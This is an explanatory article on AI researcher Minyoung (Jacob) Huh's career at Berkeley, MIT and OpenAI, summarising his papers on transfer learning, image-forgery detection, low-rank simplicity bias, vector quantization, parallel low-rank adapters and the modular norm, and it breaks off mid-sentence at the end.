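# Minyoung Huh: Career and Research from Berkeley to MIT and OpenAI

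## Who is Minyoung Huh, and where has he worked?

Minyoung Huh, who also goes by Jacob, is an AI researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He studied at the University of California, Berkeley, and did his doctoral research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In most of his papers, he studies how neural networks, the systems behind today's AI, learn from data and how they represent what they learn.

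His best-known paper is "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which he wrote with Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola. It argues that AI models are coming to encode the world in the same way, even when one has learned only from pictures and another only from text. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted it in 2024 as a position paper (one that argues for a view) and chose it for an oral presentation. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, called the idea "highly influential" and "somewhat controversial". LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a version of it for one family of networks under certain conditions.

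### Terms used throughout

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations, its layers, with a great many adjustable numbers in them, its weights. Each layer takes in a list of numbers $x$ and puts out another list,

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b),$$

where $W$ is a grid (a matrix) of weights, $b$ is a list of offsets, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that acts on each entry separately, for instance by turning negative numbers into zero. Each entry of $h$ is the activation of one artificial neuron. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. A training program runs examples through the network, measures the error in what comes out, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, over and over.

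When a trained network processes a photograph, the list of activations at a layer in the middle is the network's *representation* of that photograph at that layer. This list is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer, often thousands. If two inputs give arrows that point in similar directions, the network treats them as similar. Quanta Magazine's January 2026 article *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* gives the example of a language model in which the vector for "dog" is fairly close to those for "pet", "bark" and "furry", and farther from the one for "molasses". Researchers can't directly compare vectors from two separate networks, because the hundredth neuron in one has no particular relation to the hundredth neuron in the other. Instead, they check whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close together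 in the other.

Engineers usually give a neural network general training on a large dataset, called *pre-training*, and then adapt it to a particular task, often with far fewer examples. For example, a network might learn to name the objects in a million photographs, then learn to outline cars in street scenes from a few thousand more. Reusing what a network learned on one dataset or task for another is called *transfer learning*. How well it works depends on how well the representations learned from the first suit the second, so questions about transfer are usually also questions about representations.

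A *modality* is a type of data, such as images, text or sound.

### Berkeley

Huh's earliest listed research was about getting light into brains, which he worked on at Berkeley's Swarm Lab with Maysam Chamanzar and Michel Maharbiz. Light can stimulate or image nerve cells, but tissue scatters it, so reaching deep cells has usually meant implanting a fiber or a lens. The group used ultrasound instead. Its pressure waves change the refractive index of tissue, meaning how strongly it bends light. With the right pattern, the tissue itself guides the beam, and changing the sound moves the beam's path. Huh was the second of five authors when the group presented the method at conferences in 2016, and the fifth of ten on the 2019 paper in *Nature Communications*. Chamanzar is first and Maharbiz last on both, so Huh was presumably a junior member of someone else's project.

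From there he moved to Berkeley AI Research, the university's AI lab, and took his bachelor's degree under Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher. This led to two papers with Efros. One, written with Pulkit Agrawal and posted online in 2016, was about what makes ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, so useful for transfer learning. (Huh's homepage lists it under a 2018 workshop, so it can look more recent than it is.) The other, from 2018, presented a method for detecting manipulated photographs.

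Huh also spent time in the research arms of Google, Facebook (now Meta), Adobe and Snap, but his homepage gives no dates or projects for them. Between 2018 and 2020, he published three papers on generating or editing images without Efros or either of his MIT supervisors as co-authors. Some of these probably came from his time at the companies, but he does not say which.

### MIT

Huh did his doctoral research at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) with Phillip Isola and Pulkit Agrawal. His starting date is not public, but he was working with Isola by 2021, since the computer science bibliography dblp dates their first joint papers to that year.

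Huh's Berkeley and company papers are mostly about images. They cover what a network can learn from images, how to tell when someone has altered one, and how to make new ones. At MIT he turned to the training process itself. He describes his research as centering on "the science of deep learning and scale", where "scale" means the size of the network and of its training data. His doctoral papers are about why large networks settle on simple solutions, what goes wrong in training one awkward type of network, and whether many computers that rarely communicate can train a large model together.

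He also organized Algorithms That Learn And Scale (ATLAS), a discussion and seminar group open to anyone at MIT, on the latest trends in large-scale AI. His homepage offers people starting out in AI research a short list of pointers that he says he found useful during his doctorate.

The 2024 hypothesis grew out of the same interest in scale. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, it was increasingly clear that larger networks with more data got better at many different tasks, but the reason was unclear. "Everyone in AI research was going through an existential life crisis," Huh told Quanta Magazine. He began meeting regularly with Isola, Cheung and Wang to discuss how scaling might affect a network's representations, and about a year later the four decided to write a paper.

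### The people he wrote with

On AI papers, the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work, the last is usually the supervisor, and asterisks mark people who contributed equally. Huh is listed first on eight of the twelve AI papers on his homepage. All four names on "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" have asterisks, so his first place there does not mean that the paper is mainly his. On the last paper in the table below, he is third of six, and Tim Large and Jeremy Bernstein have the asterisks.

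The table shows which of his five main collaborators worked on which papers. The years are those in which each paper first appeared.

| Paper with Huh | Isola | Agrawal | Cheung | Wang | Bernstein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet and transfer learning (2016) | | yes | | | |
| Simplicity bias in deep networks (2021) | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Communication between AI agents (2021) | yes | | | | |
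| Physical objects that expose edited photos (2022) | yes | | | yes | |
| Training vector-quantized networks (2023) | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Training with low-rank adapters (2024) | yes | yes | yes | | yes |
| The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) | yes | | yes | yes | |
| The modular norm (2024) | yes | | | | yes |

**Phillip Isola** is on every paper in the table except the first. He is an associate professor at MIT who works on computer vision and machine learning, and he has a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences. On his page, he also lists a postdoctoral position with Efros at Berkeley and a year as a visiting scientist at OpenAI, both of which are also part of Huh's career. One of his group's ongoing questions is how far models with different training data and modalities learn similar representations. The 2024 paper is the first project he lists under that question.

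**Pulkit Agrawal** co-authored research with Huh at Berkeley, where Agrawal earned his doctorate, and later supervised him at MIT. Agrawal now directs MIT's Improbable AI Lab, which works on robotics, machine learning and perception. Their collaboration at Berkeley may be part of how Huh came to MIT, but neither man has said so publicly.

**Brian Cheung** works at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines and is the closest of the five to neuroscience. He says he studies intelligence in "natural, artificial and collective" forms. In one project, he and his colleagues simulated the evolution of vision, and eyes with lenses emerged. In 2019, he, Agrawal and three others showed that one can add the weights of many networks and still get good performance from the sum. Cheung and Isola co-authored all four papers that Huh led at MIT.

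**Tongzhou Wang** was a doctoral student in Isola's group at the same time as Huh. **Jeremy Bernstein** was a postdoctoral researcher in the group and works on optimization, the rules by which training changes a network's weights. The modular norm measures those changes so that a step size that suits a small network also suits a larger one. Bernstein and Isola have continued to publish in this area without Huh, most recently in 2025, on training networks under a strict limit on how much their output can change for a given change in the input.

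Efros has advised three of the 2024 paper's four authors, according to Quanta Magazine. He is not an author himself and thinks the paper's thesis is wrong.

### OpenAI

Huh certainly moved to OpenAI, but it is unclear when. The MIT CSAIL directory lists "Jacob Minyoung Huh" as a graduate student in an entry last updated on May 29, 2024. By July 2024 he had announced on his homepage that he "will be joining OpenAI as a member of technical staff". The sentence was still there in September 2025, when it was almost certainly out of date, so it doesn't show when he started. OpenAI gives that job title to many kinds of researchers and engineers, so it doesn't reveal much about his work.

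Two other records narrow down the date. A November 2024 copy of Isola's MIT page lists both Huh and Wang as former group members, with "PhD" beside their names. This is consistent with finished doctorates, but the label could also mean only that they had been doctoral students in the group, and it has no year. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5*, which announced a new flagship model on August 7, 2025, ends with several hundred contributors' names, including "Jacob Huh" and "Tongzhou Wang". Huh also goes by Jacob, so this is very probably him. If it is, he joined OpenAI sometime in the thirteen months after July 2024, and at least one of his co-authors on the hypothesis went there too.

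The most recent public description of his job is from January 2026, when Quanta Magazine called him "an OpenAI researcher" and referred to his time in Isola's lab in the past tense. Neither the magazine nor Huh's homepage names his team or projects. The GPT-5 announcement doesn't give roles for the people it lists or show how much each contributed.

His published research also seems to stop at the move. In July 2026, ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, listed nine of his publications, none later than 2024. The index may have missed newer work, since it lacks the 2021 paper on communication between AI agents, which Huh's homepage lists under NeurIPS, a major conference.

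## What did he find in his computer vision research?

Huh's earliest project, on guiding light with ultrasound, led to a dispute. In *Ultrasonic sculpting of virtual optical waveguides in tissue*, Chamanzar, Scopelliti and colleagues (2019) sent a beam through 8 mm of artificial tissue and through mouse brain tissue. In *The overwhelming role of ballistic photons in ultrasonically guided light through tissue*, Edrei and Scarcelli (2022) got a similar spot of light with an ordinary lens and called the improvement from ultrasound "marginal at best". Chamanzar, Scopelliti and colleagues (2022), this time without Huh, replied that their critics had simulated the wrong kind of light guide. In *Enhanced light focusing inside scattering media with shaped ultrasound*, Mestre-Torà and Duocastella (2023), a separate group in Barcelona, reported that ultrasound focused light seven times better than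 optics placed outside the material.

### What makes ImageNet useful

By 2016, computer vision researchers routinely pre-trained networks on ImageNet before adapting ("fine-tuning") them to other tasks. The standard version of ImageNet has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog. Researchers disagreed about why pre-training on ImageNet worked so well. Some credited the number of photographs, some the number of classes, and some the fine distinctions between classes. Huh, Agrawal and Efros tested these explanations in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016) by altering the dataset and measuring how performance on other tasks changed.

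They trained AlexNet, then a popular network design, from scratch on each altered version. They reduced the number of photographs by drawing a random sample from each class. They reduced the number of classes, without losing any photographs, by merging labels using WordNet, a tree of concepts in which narrow categories branch off from broader ones. They then fine-tuned the networks on three tasks: finding 20 kinds of object in photographs (PASCAL VOC 2007), recognizing what people in a photograph are doing (PASCAL VOC 2012), and sorting photographs into 397 kinds of scene (SUN).

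The table shows the main scores for objects and scenes. The object score is mean average precision, which reaches 100 if a network finds every object and ranks all its correct detections above its false alarms. The scene score is the percentage of scenes classified correctly.

| Pre-training data | PASCAL objects | SUN scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of ImageNet | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| 1,000 classes, 500 photographs each | 57.0 | 49.7 |
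| 500 classes, 1,000 photographs each | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| All photographs, 127 broad classes | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| ImageNet without PASCAL's 20 kinds of object | 57.8 | |
| Places, a dataset of scenes | 53.8 | |
| No pre-training | 41.3 | 35.7 |

The last row, which comes from earlier papers, gives a sense of scale. Pre-training on all of ImageNet adds 17 points on PASCAL objects. With half the photographs, a network keeps 15.7 of those points, and with 127 broad classes it keeps 14.2. Even removing every class that appears in the PASCAL task costs only half a point. On actions, merging the labels down to 486 classes raised the score slightly, by 0.6 points. (The paper's figures for smaller samples don't quite agree. For a quarter of the photographs, the text gives 54.6 on PASCAL objects and a table gives 52.5.)

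More training data could also hurt performance. The team split ImageNet into one half of mostly living things and another of mostly inanimate objects, and trained networks on one half or both. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, the network trained on both halves did worse on each half than a network trained on that half alone. Training all the layers for much longer removed the problem for the inanimate half but not for the living one.

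Perhaps the most surprising result is that a network trained on only the 127 broad classes could still tell many narrow ones apart, even without labels for them. Its accuracy was only about 15% lower than that of a network trained on the narrow classes directly. The study measured how useful the representations were and did not test whether they matched, so it does not amount to an early version of the 2024 hypothesis about convergence.

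Huh and colleagues concluded that most of the choices people thought critical "do not significantly affect transfer performance". That seems right for object detection but a little strong for scenes, where using the 127 broad classes loses 3.5 of the 16.5 points that pre-training adds. They also noted that they had tried only one network design, and that PASCAL and SUN might be too similar to ImageNet to be a hard test.

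Later work supports the second worry. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better? (2018)* found that networks with higher ImageNet scores usually transfer better, though pre-training helps less when the new task has plenty of its own data. But *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets? (2023)* found that ImageNet accuracy is a good guide mainly to performance on other sets of web images, and is less informative for many real-world datasets from other sources.

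The 2018 workshop date on Huh's homepage is almost certainly a mistake, since the project page lists the study as a talk at a 2016 NIPS workshop. Huh and colleagues also submitted it to CVPR 2017, a leading vision conference, but ML Anthology doesn't list it there, so it was probably never a full conference paper.

### Detecting spliced photographs

The second Berkeley paper with Efros, *Fighting Fake News*, is about splices, photographs into which someone has pasted part of another photograph. Huh, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a network only on real photographs, because there are too many ways to fake a photograph for any collection of fakes to cover. They used *self-supervised learning*, in which the training signal is already in the data, so nobody has to write labels. The signal is EXIF metadata, the information that a digital camera stores in an image file, such as the camera's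 make, the focal length and the exposure settings. Different cameras and settings leave faint traces in the pixels, and the network learns to detect them.

The method has four steps.

1. The team took random patches of 128 by 128 pixels from 400,000 photographs on Flickr. The network receives two patches from different photographs and estimates, for each of 80 kinds of metadata, the probability that both have the same value.
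2. Forgers often resize, blur or recompress an image to hide their work. The team did this to some training patches too, and the network also estimates whether both patches went through the same processing. This adds three probabilities, for a total of 83.
3. A second, much smaller network turns the 83 probabilities into one. If $x_{ij}$ is the list of probabilities for patches $i$ and $j$, their consistency is $c_{ij} = p(\text{same photograph} \mid x_{ij})$. Real photographs supply the right answers here as well.
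4. To check a new photograph, the program lays a grid of patches over it and compares every patch with every other. Each patch then has its own map of the parts of the photograph that match it. A clustering algorithm finds the pattern that most of these maps share, which becomes the final map.

The program never reads the metadata of the photograph it is checking, so a forger gains nothing by deleting it.

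One example in the paper is a photograph with a car pasted in from another. The two source photographs came from a Nikon and a Kodak camera, with different focal lengths and compression settings. For a photograph of ordinary shape, the grid has 25 × 18 = 450 patches, which form about 101,000 pairs. Ideally, two background patches get a high consistency score, while a background patch and a car patch get a low one. The map for a background patch is then high everywhere except on the car, and the map for a car patch is the reverse. Most patches are background, so their pattern dominates. The scores don't show which region was inserted, so the method treats the smaller one as the insert.

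Surprisingly, the network predicted the "user comment" field better than any other kind of metadata. The field turned out to contain codes from camera manufacturers and notes from photo-editing software, including a popular filter app.

The team tested the method on five datasets to see how well it finds the pasted region. One new dataset has 201 images from the parody news site The Onion and from a Reddit forum where people edit photographs for fun. Scores are mean average precision over pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The "same-photograph network" is a simpler version that skips the metadata and learns directly whether two patches come from one photograph.

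| Dataset | Metadata method | Same-photograph network | Best hand-designed method | Network trained on fakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Columbia (180 simple splices) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Carvalho (94 images) | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Realistic Tampering (220 images) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| In-the-Wild (201 images) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Automatic splices (55 images) | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

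These were very good results for a system that had never seen a fake. It's less clear how much the metadata mattered. It helped a great deal on two datasets, but on the other three the simpler network came close or did slightly better, and Huh and his co-authors noticed that the gap between the two was shrinking as training went on. They also started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, so the method depended indirectly on human labels.

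The method performed poorly on the Realistic Tampering dataset. Many of the dataset's splices are so small that the grid can miss them. In others, the forger copied something from elsewhere in the same photograph, so the metadata match. On the easier task of detecting whether an image contains a splice, the method scored 0.98 on Columbia but only 0.55 on Realistic Tampering. Very bright or dark areas, such as an overexposed sky, also caused false alarms. Huh and his coauthors added that they couldn't tell which visual cues the network used, and that a forger who adapted to the detector would be much harder to catch.

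### Totems

In 2022 Huh returned to forged photographs as the third of seven authors on a paper that took a physical approach. The idea seems to be mainly Jingwei Ma's, because Ma had already presented it in an MIT thesis under Antonio Torralba, *Totems* (2021). Ma, Chai and colleagues (2022), in *Totems*, put glass balls in front of the scene before taking the photograph. Each ball shows a distorted view of the scene from a slightly different position. A forger who removes a person from the photograph must also remove them from every ball, with the right distortion, without knowing the exact size and optical properties of the glass.

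The defender does know them. For each pixel inside a ball, a program calculates how the light bent as it entered and left the ball, and uses this to find the line along which the light crossed the room. It then fits a neural radiance field, a network that gives the color and density at any point in a 3D scene, to all these lines at once, while correcting its estimate of where the balls are. The program uses this model to render what the camera should have recorded, and compares the result with the photograph patch by patch.

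The totem method's mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached 0.74 on spliced-in people and 0.67 on people removed with Photoshop. Huh's 2018 method scored 0.04 on both. The comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage, since some of the edits combined images with the same camera metadata, and it can't detect those. Totems also need far more preparation. The experiments used four balls, a calibrated camera and hand-drawn outlines of each ball, and the check was too slow for real-time use. If the forger crops out the balls, the method can't verify the photograph.

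### Generating images

Huh's other image papers are about making pictures, mostly with generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator makes images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The discriminator is normally discarded after training, but *Feedback Adversarial Learning* (Huh, Sun and Zhang, 2019) keeps it and feeds its map of which regions look fake back to the generator for another try. On celebrity faces, a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better) was 22.56 for an ordinary GAN. With feedback, it was 26.49 on the first try but fell to 18.52 by the third. *Adversarial Feedback Loop* (2018), by another group, had already presented a similar idea. *Transforming and Projecting Images into Class-conditional Generative Networks* (Huh, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which began during an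 internship at Adobe, describes a search for the input that makes a GAN reproduce a user's photograph, so that the user can edit it, for instance by changing a dog's breed. The GAN was strongly biased towards objects in the center of the picture, so the method also searched for the shift, size and brightness that suited it best. An earlier paper, from 2018, combined several photographs of an object to show it from a new angle.

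### Image forensics and pre-training now

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, have since replaced GANs as the default way to generate images. They have also changed the forensic problem. A wholly generated picture has no pasted region, so comparing its parts may reveal nothing.

In *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), Zhong, Zou and colleagues adapted the metadata idea to this problem. They trained a network on about 930,000 real photographs to predict 14 kinds of metadata from fine pixel noise. Their detector flagged any image whose representation in this network was unlike those of real photographs. Trained without any generated images, it averaged 89% accuracy on nine diffusion models but only 72% on eight GANs. A second version, also trained on the output of one GAN, reached about 95% on diffusion models and 94% on GANs. A rival detector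 trained on diffusion images scored 92% on diffusion models but 51% on GANs, which is about the same as guessing.

Metadata is still a useful training signal, and detectors can now work on images from generators that were not in their training data. How far this extends is uncertain, because none of the 17 generators in the test appears to be newer than 2023, and blurring and JPEG compression, both routine online, make detection harder.

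Other researchers protect images in advance, as the totem team did. *VisGuard (2025)* hides a link to the original inside an image of a chart. The link survives tampering, so a reader can compare an altered chart with the original. Unlike a totem, this protects only images whose creator embedded the link.

In 2016 Huh and colleagues noted that no self-supervised method had yet beaten ImageNet's labels for pre-training. Zhong and colleagues now describe self-supervised learning as a central approach in computer vision, and say that the most important choice is arguably the training task. In their results, for example, CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, represents generated images and real photographs similarly, while the metadata network clearly separates them. A detector that relied on CLIP averaged only 63% on the diffusion models. The two detectors also differ in design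 and in how they process the image, so the comparison isn't a clean test of pre-training, but it suggests that the 2016 finding doesn't extend to tasks like this one, where the content of the picture is of little help.

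## What did he learn at MIT about how neural networks train?

In his doctoral thesis, *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Huh asked whether machines, like humans, tend toward simple explanations. Drawing on three of his papers, he argued that neural networks tend to find simple representations and converge on a common one as they improve (the 2024 hypothesis). Because this convergence takes ever larger models, he argued, researchers need more efficient ways to train them. MIT accepted the thesis for a doctorate dated September 2024, confirming that he finished the degree.

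### Deep networks and low rank

Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples. Such a network could memorize its examples and fail on new ones, yet large networks usually do well on new data. Huh looked for part of the explanation in depth, the number of layers. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) began by training networks on linear functions, which a single layer can express exactly. Shallow networks fit the training data perfectly, but deeper ones, surprisingly, did worse. The error grew with both the depth of the network and the *rank* of the function, the number of independent directions it uses.

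A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are those amounts. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. In a trained network almost none are exactly zero, so this count is uninformative. *Effective rank* takes their relative sizes into account. With $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, it is the exponential of their entropy:

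$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

Two singular values in proportion 0.5 and 0.5 give an effective rank of $\exp(0.693) = 2$. In proportion 0.9 and 0.1, they give $\exp(0.325) \approx 1.38$, because one of the matrix's two directions dominates. Huh and his co-authors leave out the exponential, so the "effective ranks" on their graphs are entropies (0.69 and 0.33 in these examples). This doesn't change which matrix has the higher effective rank.

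For a set of inputs, they took the representations just before the output layer, computed the similarity of every pair, and found the effective rank of the resulting table. A low effective rank means that the representations vary in only a few independent ways.

Their conjecture is that, of all the possible settings of a network's weights, the share that gives low-rank representations grows with depth. Training a deep network is then more likely to end at one of them. They tested this in several ways:

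- They drew 4,096 random settings of the weights at each of several depths, from 1 to 16 layers. Even without training, deeper networks had lower effective ranks.
- They trained nonlinear networks of different depths until all had zero training error. Training moved the effective rank toward that of the task, but the deeper networks still ended lower. Networks with 4 or 8 layers did best on new data, so a lower rank isn't always better.
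- They trained linear networks with five different optimizers, and also simply picked the best of 100,000 random settings. Depth lowered the effective rank every time, so gradient descent can't be the only cause.
- They started shallow linear networks from the kind of low-rank weights typical of a 32-layer one. The shallow networks still tended to end at higher ranks.

They proved something much narrower. Their theorem covers *linear* networks, which have no function $\sigma$ between the layers, so the whole network is one product of matrices, $W_d \cdots W_1$. If the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution and the layers are infinitely wide, adding a layer never raises the effective rank of that product. As a simple illustration, suppose a layer stretches one direction three times as much as another, which gives an effective rank of about 1.75. Two such layers in a row, with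 their directions lined up, stretch it nine times as much, and the effective rank falls to 1.38.

The theorem does not cover training, and the paper has only measurements for nonlinear networks. In the abstract of the first version, Huh and his co-authors emphasized a proof for the limiting linear case. In the published 2023 abstract, they wrote "we conjecture" instead, which fits the evidence better. Between the two versions, Huh (2022) submitted the work as his MIT master's thesis.

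### Splitting one layer into several

If depth lowers rank, and low rank helps, engineers might want the depth without the extra complexity. The team replaces a layer's matrix $W$ with a product such as $W_4W_3W_2W_1$, with no nonlinear function in between, so they can multiply the four matrices back into one after training. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has about a million weights during training instead of 262,000, but the finished network is no bigger than before. It can also express exactly the same functions, provided that the middle matrices aren't too narrow, so the extra matrices change only the path that training takes.

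The table shows the percentage of test images that networks classified correctly. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes.

| Network and dataset | Matrices per layer | Original | Split | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 86.9 | 89.0 | 2.1 |
| Six-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 6.5 |
| AlexNet (8 layers), ImageNet | 2 | 57.3 | 59.1 | 1.8 |
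| ResNet10 (10 layers), ImageNet | 2 | 62.8 | 63.7 | 0.9 |
| ResNet18 (18 layers), ImageNet | 2 | 67.3 | 67.7 | 0.4 |

(The paper's text credits fourfold splitting with gains of 2.8 and 6.3 on CIFAR, but its tables give those figures for twofold splitting plus a separate penalty on large weights.)

The gains shrank as the original network got deeper, and from ResNet34 on, splitting made the results worse. The conjecture would predict this, since a deep network already has plenty of the bias. It also limits the trick's practical value, because most networks that people care about are deep.

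Penalizing effective rank directly added nothing on CIFAR-10 and only 0.2 points on CIFAR-100, though it should help if low rank is why splitting helps. Huh and colleagues suggest that splitting combines the effects of depth and gradient descent, which a penalty may not reproduce. That is plausible, but their experiments don't rule out that splitting helps mainly in another way, such as by making training easier.

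### What later theory adds

The general idea has solid support for linear networks. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) lists several proofs that gradient descent leads them to low-rank solutions. It calls the corresponding work on nonlinear networks "rather sparse" and adds evidence of low-rank weights in networks with one hidden layer. Other proofs show that sufficiently deep networks with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, tend toward low rank in some settings.

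Depth is probably not the only source of simplicity, though. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved that when a two-layer network starts with small weights, its features cluster around a few directions early in training, however wide the network is. For some kinds of data, the bias toward simplicity grew stronger later in training. Their image experiments suggested that features from the middle of training may work better on unfamiliar data, so simplicity can hurt performance.

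The amount of data also affects which rule a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which means minimizing the length of the rule plus the length of whatever the rule fails to predict. With few examples, a crude shortcut, such as recognizing cows by the grass they stand on, gives the shortest total. As examples accumulate, a complicated rule can give a shorter total because it leaves less unpredicted. Networks followed this predicted sequence on a partly synthetic benchmark. This kind of simplicity differs from low rank, so the paper doesn't directly test Huh's conjecture, and none of these results proves the conjecture for deep nonlinear networks in general.

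### Training with a codebook

Some neural networks use vector quantization, in which a layer rounds every representation to the nearest entry in a *codebook*, a limited list of vectors. This turns an image or a sound into a series of symbols, which is useful for compressing or generating it, but these networks are known to be hard to train.

The rounding breaks the gradient, which the training program uses to adjust each weight. Suppose the codes are whole numbers and the network produces 2.3, which rounds to 2. If a slightly different weight gives 2.31, the result is still 2. The error doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and the earlier layers learn nothing. The usual workaround, the *straight-through estimator*, passes the gradient back as if the rounding hadn't happened. This works well if the code is close to the original vector, but the error in the gradient can grow with the distance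 between them.

In *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023), Huh, Cheung and colleagues found that this distance tends to grow. The network's representations move as it learns. An extra term in the training objective pulls each chosen code along with them, but an unchosen code gets no gradient and stays where it is, so it becomes even less likely to be chosen. In one experiment, more than 95% of the codes were unused after several training steps.

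The paper has three repairs.

1. All codes share an adjustable average and spread: $c^{(i)} = c_{\text{mean}} + c_{\text{std}} \cdot c_{\text{signal}}^{(i)}$. When the shared values change, even unused codes move with the data.
2. The program alternates between two updates. It first fits the codebook to the current representations, then trains the rest of the network, so the rounding error is smaller when it matters.
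3. Codes normally move toward where the representations were one step earlier. The program uses the gradient to estimate where the representations are about to go, and moves the codes there.

An older remedy replaces each unused code with a randomly chosen current representation. The table compares accuracy on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last column shows the accuracy when all three repairs are combined with this older remedy.

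| Network | Neither | Repair 1 only | Older remedy only | Everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 47.2 | 55.7 | 54.4 | 57.9 |
| ResNet18 | 64.1 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| Small vision transformer | 48.6 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 56.7 |

The first repair accounts for most of the improvement in the two older designs. In the transformer, the older remedy works better than any single repair, but the combination works better still. The methods also helped networks reconstruct images. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared error fell from 0.0057 to 0.0017 with all the methods and a standard normalization step, while the best existing method in the comparison reached 0.0032. The alternating updates add about 5% to the computation in their lightest form and roughly double it with four codebook updates per step.

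### A common language for agents

In a smaller project, *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) used representations as a language. AI agents that cooperate without a central controller need signals they all understand, and finding them by trial and error can take many generations. Lin and colleagues instead used an autoencoder, a network that compresses what it observes into a short code and learns to reconstruct the observation from it. The agents broadcast these codes to each other, which was enough for a common language to develop, and they performed well in several environments. The agents can understand each other's messages because the messages describe the same world, an idea close to the one behind the 2024 hypothesis.

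### LoRA-the-Explorer

Training a large network usually takes many processors that exchange updates at every step, so they need fast connections and a lot of memory. LoRA-the-Explorer is an attempt to manage with less of both. It builds on low-rank adaptation, the method of *LoRA* (2021), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains only a small correction:

$$W + sBA.$$

Here $s$ is a fixed number, and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and the correction has rank 8, $B$ and $A$ have 16,000 entries in total, compared with a million in $W$. Engineers commonly use such *adapters* for fine-tuning.

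In *Training Neural Networks from Scratch with Parallel Low-Rank Adapters*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tried using low-rank adapters for pre-training. Training with a single adapter did clearly worse than ordinary training. This is consistent with the 2021 paper, which was about the representations a network ends up with. Reaching those representations can still require changing the weights in many directions, and the team found that the rank of the gradient tends to rise during training.

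Their solution relies on the fact that several low-rank matrices can add up to a high-rank one. For example, 32 adapters of rank 64 can reach a combined rank of 2,048, more than the largest dimension of the network they mainly used (1,536). Training goes in rounds:

1. Each machine receives a copy of the main weights and has its own adapter, with different random starting values.
2. It trains only the adapter, on its own share of the data, for a set number of steps without contacting the others.
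3. The machines send in their adapters. The program averages the corrections and adds the result to the main weights.
4. The machines receive the new weights, cancel the part of their correction that is now in them, and continue.

A small vision transformer trained on ImageNet100 with 32 adapters, merged every 10 steps, reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for ordinary training. Merging every 100 steps cut accuracy to 61.0%, so the merges can't be too far apart. Rank matters even more. The paper's table gives two different accuracies at rank 8, 58.2% and 44.0%, for what looks like the same setup.

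On the full ImageNet, the method needed 40% more training examples to reach the same 68% accuracy. It was ahead at first but fell behind near the end. Huh and colleagues estimate that, in return, each device could handle a model three times as large with roughly half the communication. They call this analysis hypothetical. It assumes that the main weights are stored in compressed form, which would slow each step by about 20%. The first version of the paper has a notice that the transformer experiments used a nonstandard scaling factor, so anyone using the standard one would need different settings. Huh and colleagues posted a revision in July 2024.

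Huh and colleagues describe their method as a proof of concept that still needs tests on larger models. *ReLoRA*, a method from around the same time, had been tried on a larger scale. It trains and merges adapters one after another, and it matched ordinary training on language models with up to 1.3 billion weights while using less memory and time. Huh and colleagues say that ReLoRA needs an initial period of ordinary training and that their own method does not.

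In *OP-LoRA* (2024), Teterwak, Saenko and colleagues use an extra network to produce an adapter's weights and discard that network after training, an idea similar to Huh's layer splitting. *ALTO* (2026) spreads many adapters across processors that never exchange adapter weights, but it aims to train separate adapters efficiently, whereas Huh's method merges them into one model. Slow connections are still a problem for adapters. In *Train High, Ship Low* (2026), a rank-64 adapter for a language model with 1.7 billion weights takes up 139.5 megabytes. Sending it at 62.5 megabits per second takes about 18 seconds, longer than the 15 seconds of computation for each update.

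### The modular norm

The *learning rate* controls how far each training step moves the weights. The best value often changes when engineers make a network wider or deeper, and searching for it again on a large model takes a lot of computation. To address this, *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures each step by its effect on what the network computes.

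For a single layer, the size of a change $\Delta W$ is the most it can magnify an input, with both input and output measured by the root mean square of their entries. The size of a change to the whole network is the largest of these, after scaling:

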